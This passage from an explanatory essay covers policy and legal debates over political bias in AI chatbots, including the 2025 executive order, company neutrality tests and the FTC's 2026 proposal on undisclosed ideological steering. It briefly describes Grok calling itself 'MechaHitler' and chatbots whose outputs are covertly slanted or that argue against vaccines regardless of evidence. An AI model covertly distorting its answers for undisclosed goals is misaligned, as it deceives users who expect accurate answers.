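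Private companies can keep a harmful chatbot off popular services but can't prevent it from existing. A government could punish the person who runs it. But in the United States, the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and Fisher and colleagues warn that rules on how companies moderate content could violate it. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

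### The order on "woke AI" and the companies' own tests

The American government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

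The order doesn't stop anyone from selling a partisan chatbot to the public. The example it gives of ideological dogma is diversity and inclusion policy, which comes from one side of politics. The New Republic notes that Trump signed the order two weeks after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and that by September every federal agency could buy "Grok for Government" for 42 cents. This doesn't necessarily breach the order, because the business version of Grok that the New York Times tested was much more neutral than the public one.

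Agencies need a way to check for neutrality, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests in late 2025. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from several political angles. An AI grader looked for faults such as stating a personal opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of matching requests, such as one for an argument for a Democratic policy and one for an argument for its Republican counterpart, and checked whether a model helped equally with both. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models on this test.

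These tests are closer to everyday use than the Political Compass, and Anthropic's pairs make unequal treatment easy to spot. But each company designed its own test and used its own models to grade the answers. The results also depend on the format, as the Washington Post's 30-word limit showed. A high score for evenness therefore doesn't show that a model is neutral in general.

An openly partisan chatbot would fail both tests by design, so the results would be more useful as information for buyers. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a system's leanings on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries.

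### Is an undisclosed slant a deception?

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, proposed a policy that bears on the difference between open and covert slants. According to the FTC (2026), companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological goals could be deceiving their customers. Ordinary mistakes would not count as deception. In *The Hidden Agenda*, aicentral lists four motives that the proposal treats alike, including a company's own convictions and its efforts to comply with state anti-discrimination laws.

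A company could avoid the problem by disclosing the slant. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to correct the impression that the system aims for the best possible answer, and that small print would not be enough. The further the product departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

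Arya's statement that it has conservative principles might not meet that standard, because a customer could still assume that it is meant to be accurate. The parents' chatbot might meet it with a permanent banner saying that it argues against vaccines regardless of the evidence. Disclosure rules address deception, so they do little to protect outsiders whom the chatbot's users may harm.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth. This is Rozado's line-drawing problem applied to a federal agency. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes one of the proposal's examples, a company that trains its model to correct for "historical injustices" in a factual answer. Some people would call that a distortion, and others would say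 it fixes a distortion already in the data.

The proposal was also meant to respond to a December 2025 executive order, which had told the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, with a Colorado law as the main target. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds that the statement hardly makes that case and instead sets out a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI models. As Mondaq points out, a policy statement creates no new legal obligations by itself. It indicates how the agency would apply the existing law on deception.

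### The argument in late 2026

In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of nearly all powerful models, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, were extremely secular and extremely progressive. Without accountability, he warned, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat". He called on Congress to pass protections for free speech.

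The New Republic replied that there was no evidence of companies secretly building their politics into chatbots, except for Musk's, which had repeatedly changed Grok after he complained about its answers. It also compared the speech to years of conservative complaints about social media, for which a 2021 New York University report found no reliable evidence.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Most leading chatbots lean left on most tests, and Meta acknowledged this in April 2025, though it attributed the lean to the training data. But a lean doesn't show that developers intended it, as Rozado himself has warned, and the best-documented case of deliberate political steering is the one Vance treated as a possible exception. The findings about social media don't settle the question either, because they concern a different technology.

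The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* finds Vance inconsistent because he had argued against "excessive regulation" of AI in Paris in February 2025. The tension was already present in the Paris speech, where, according to The Christian Post's *Vance warns AI being weaponized to 'rewrite history, surveil, censor speech'*, he also promised that the administration would ensure American AI was free from ideological bias. That is hard to do without some control over what companies build.

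Officials may be able to influence chatbots without a new law. In February 2026 the head of the FTC warned Apple that favouring left-wing outlets in its news service might be illegal. Apple later included Newsmax, a right-wing broadcaster, among the news sources for its Siri AI. *The New Republic* has linked the two events, but Apple has not explained the choice, and its list also includes CNN, the BBC and *The Guardian*.

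Any law would have to pass a Congress that Vance's party no longer controls, since Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November (WPXI, *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses*). A law requiring chatbots to be politically balanced would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. A narrow duty to disclose deliberate political tuning would probably have a better chance, because a company could comply and still sell a conservative or a progressive chatbot.
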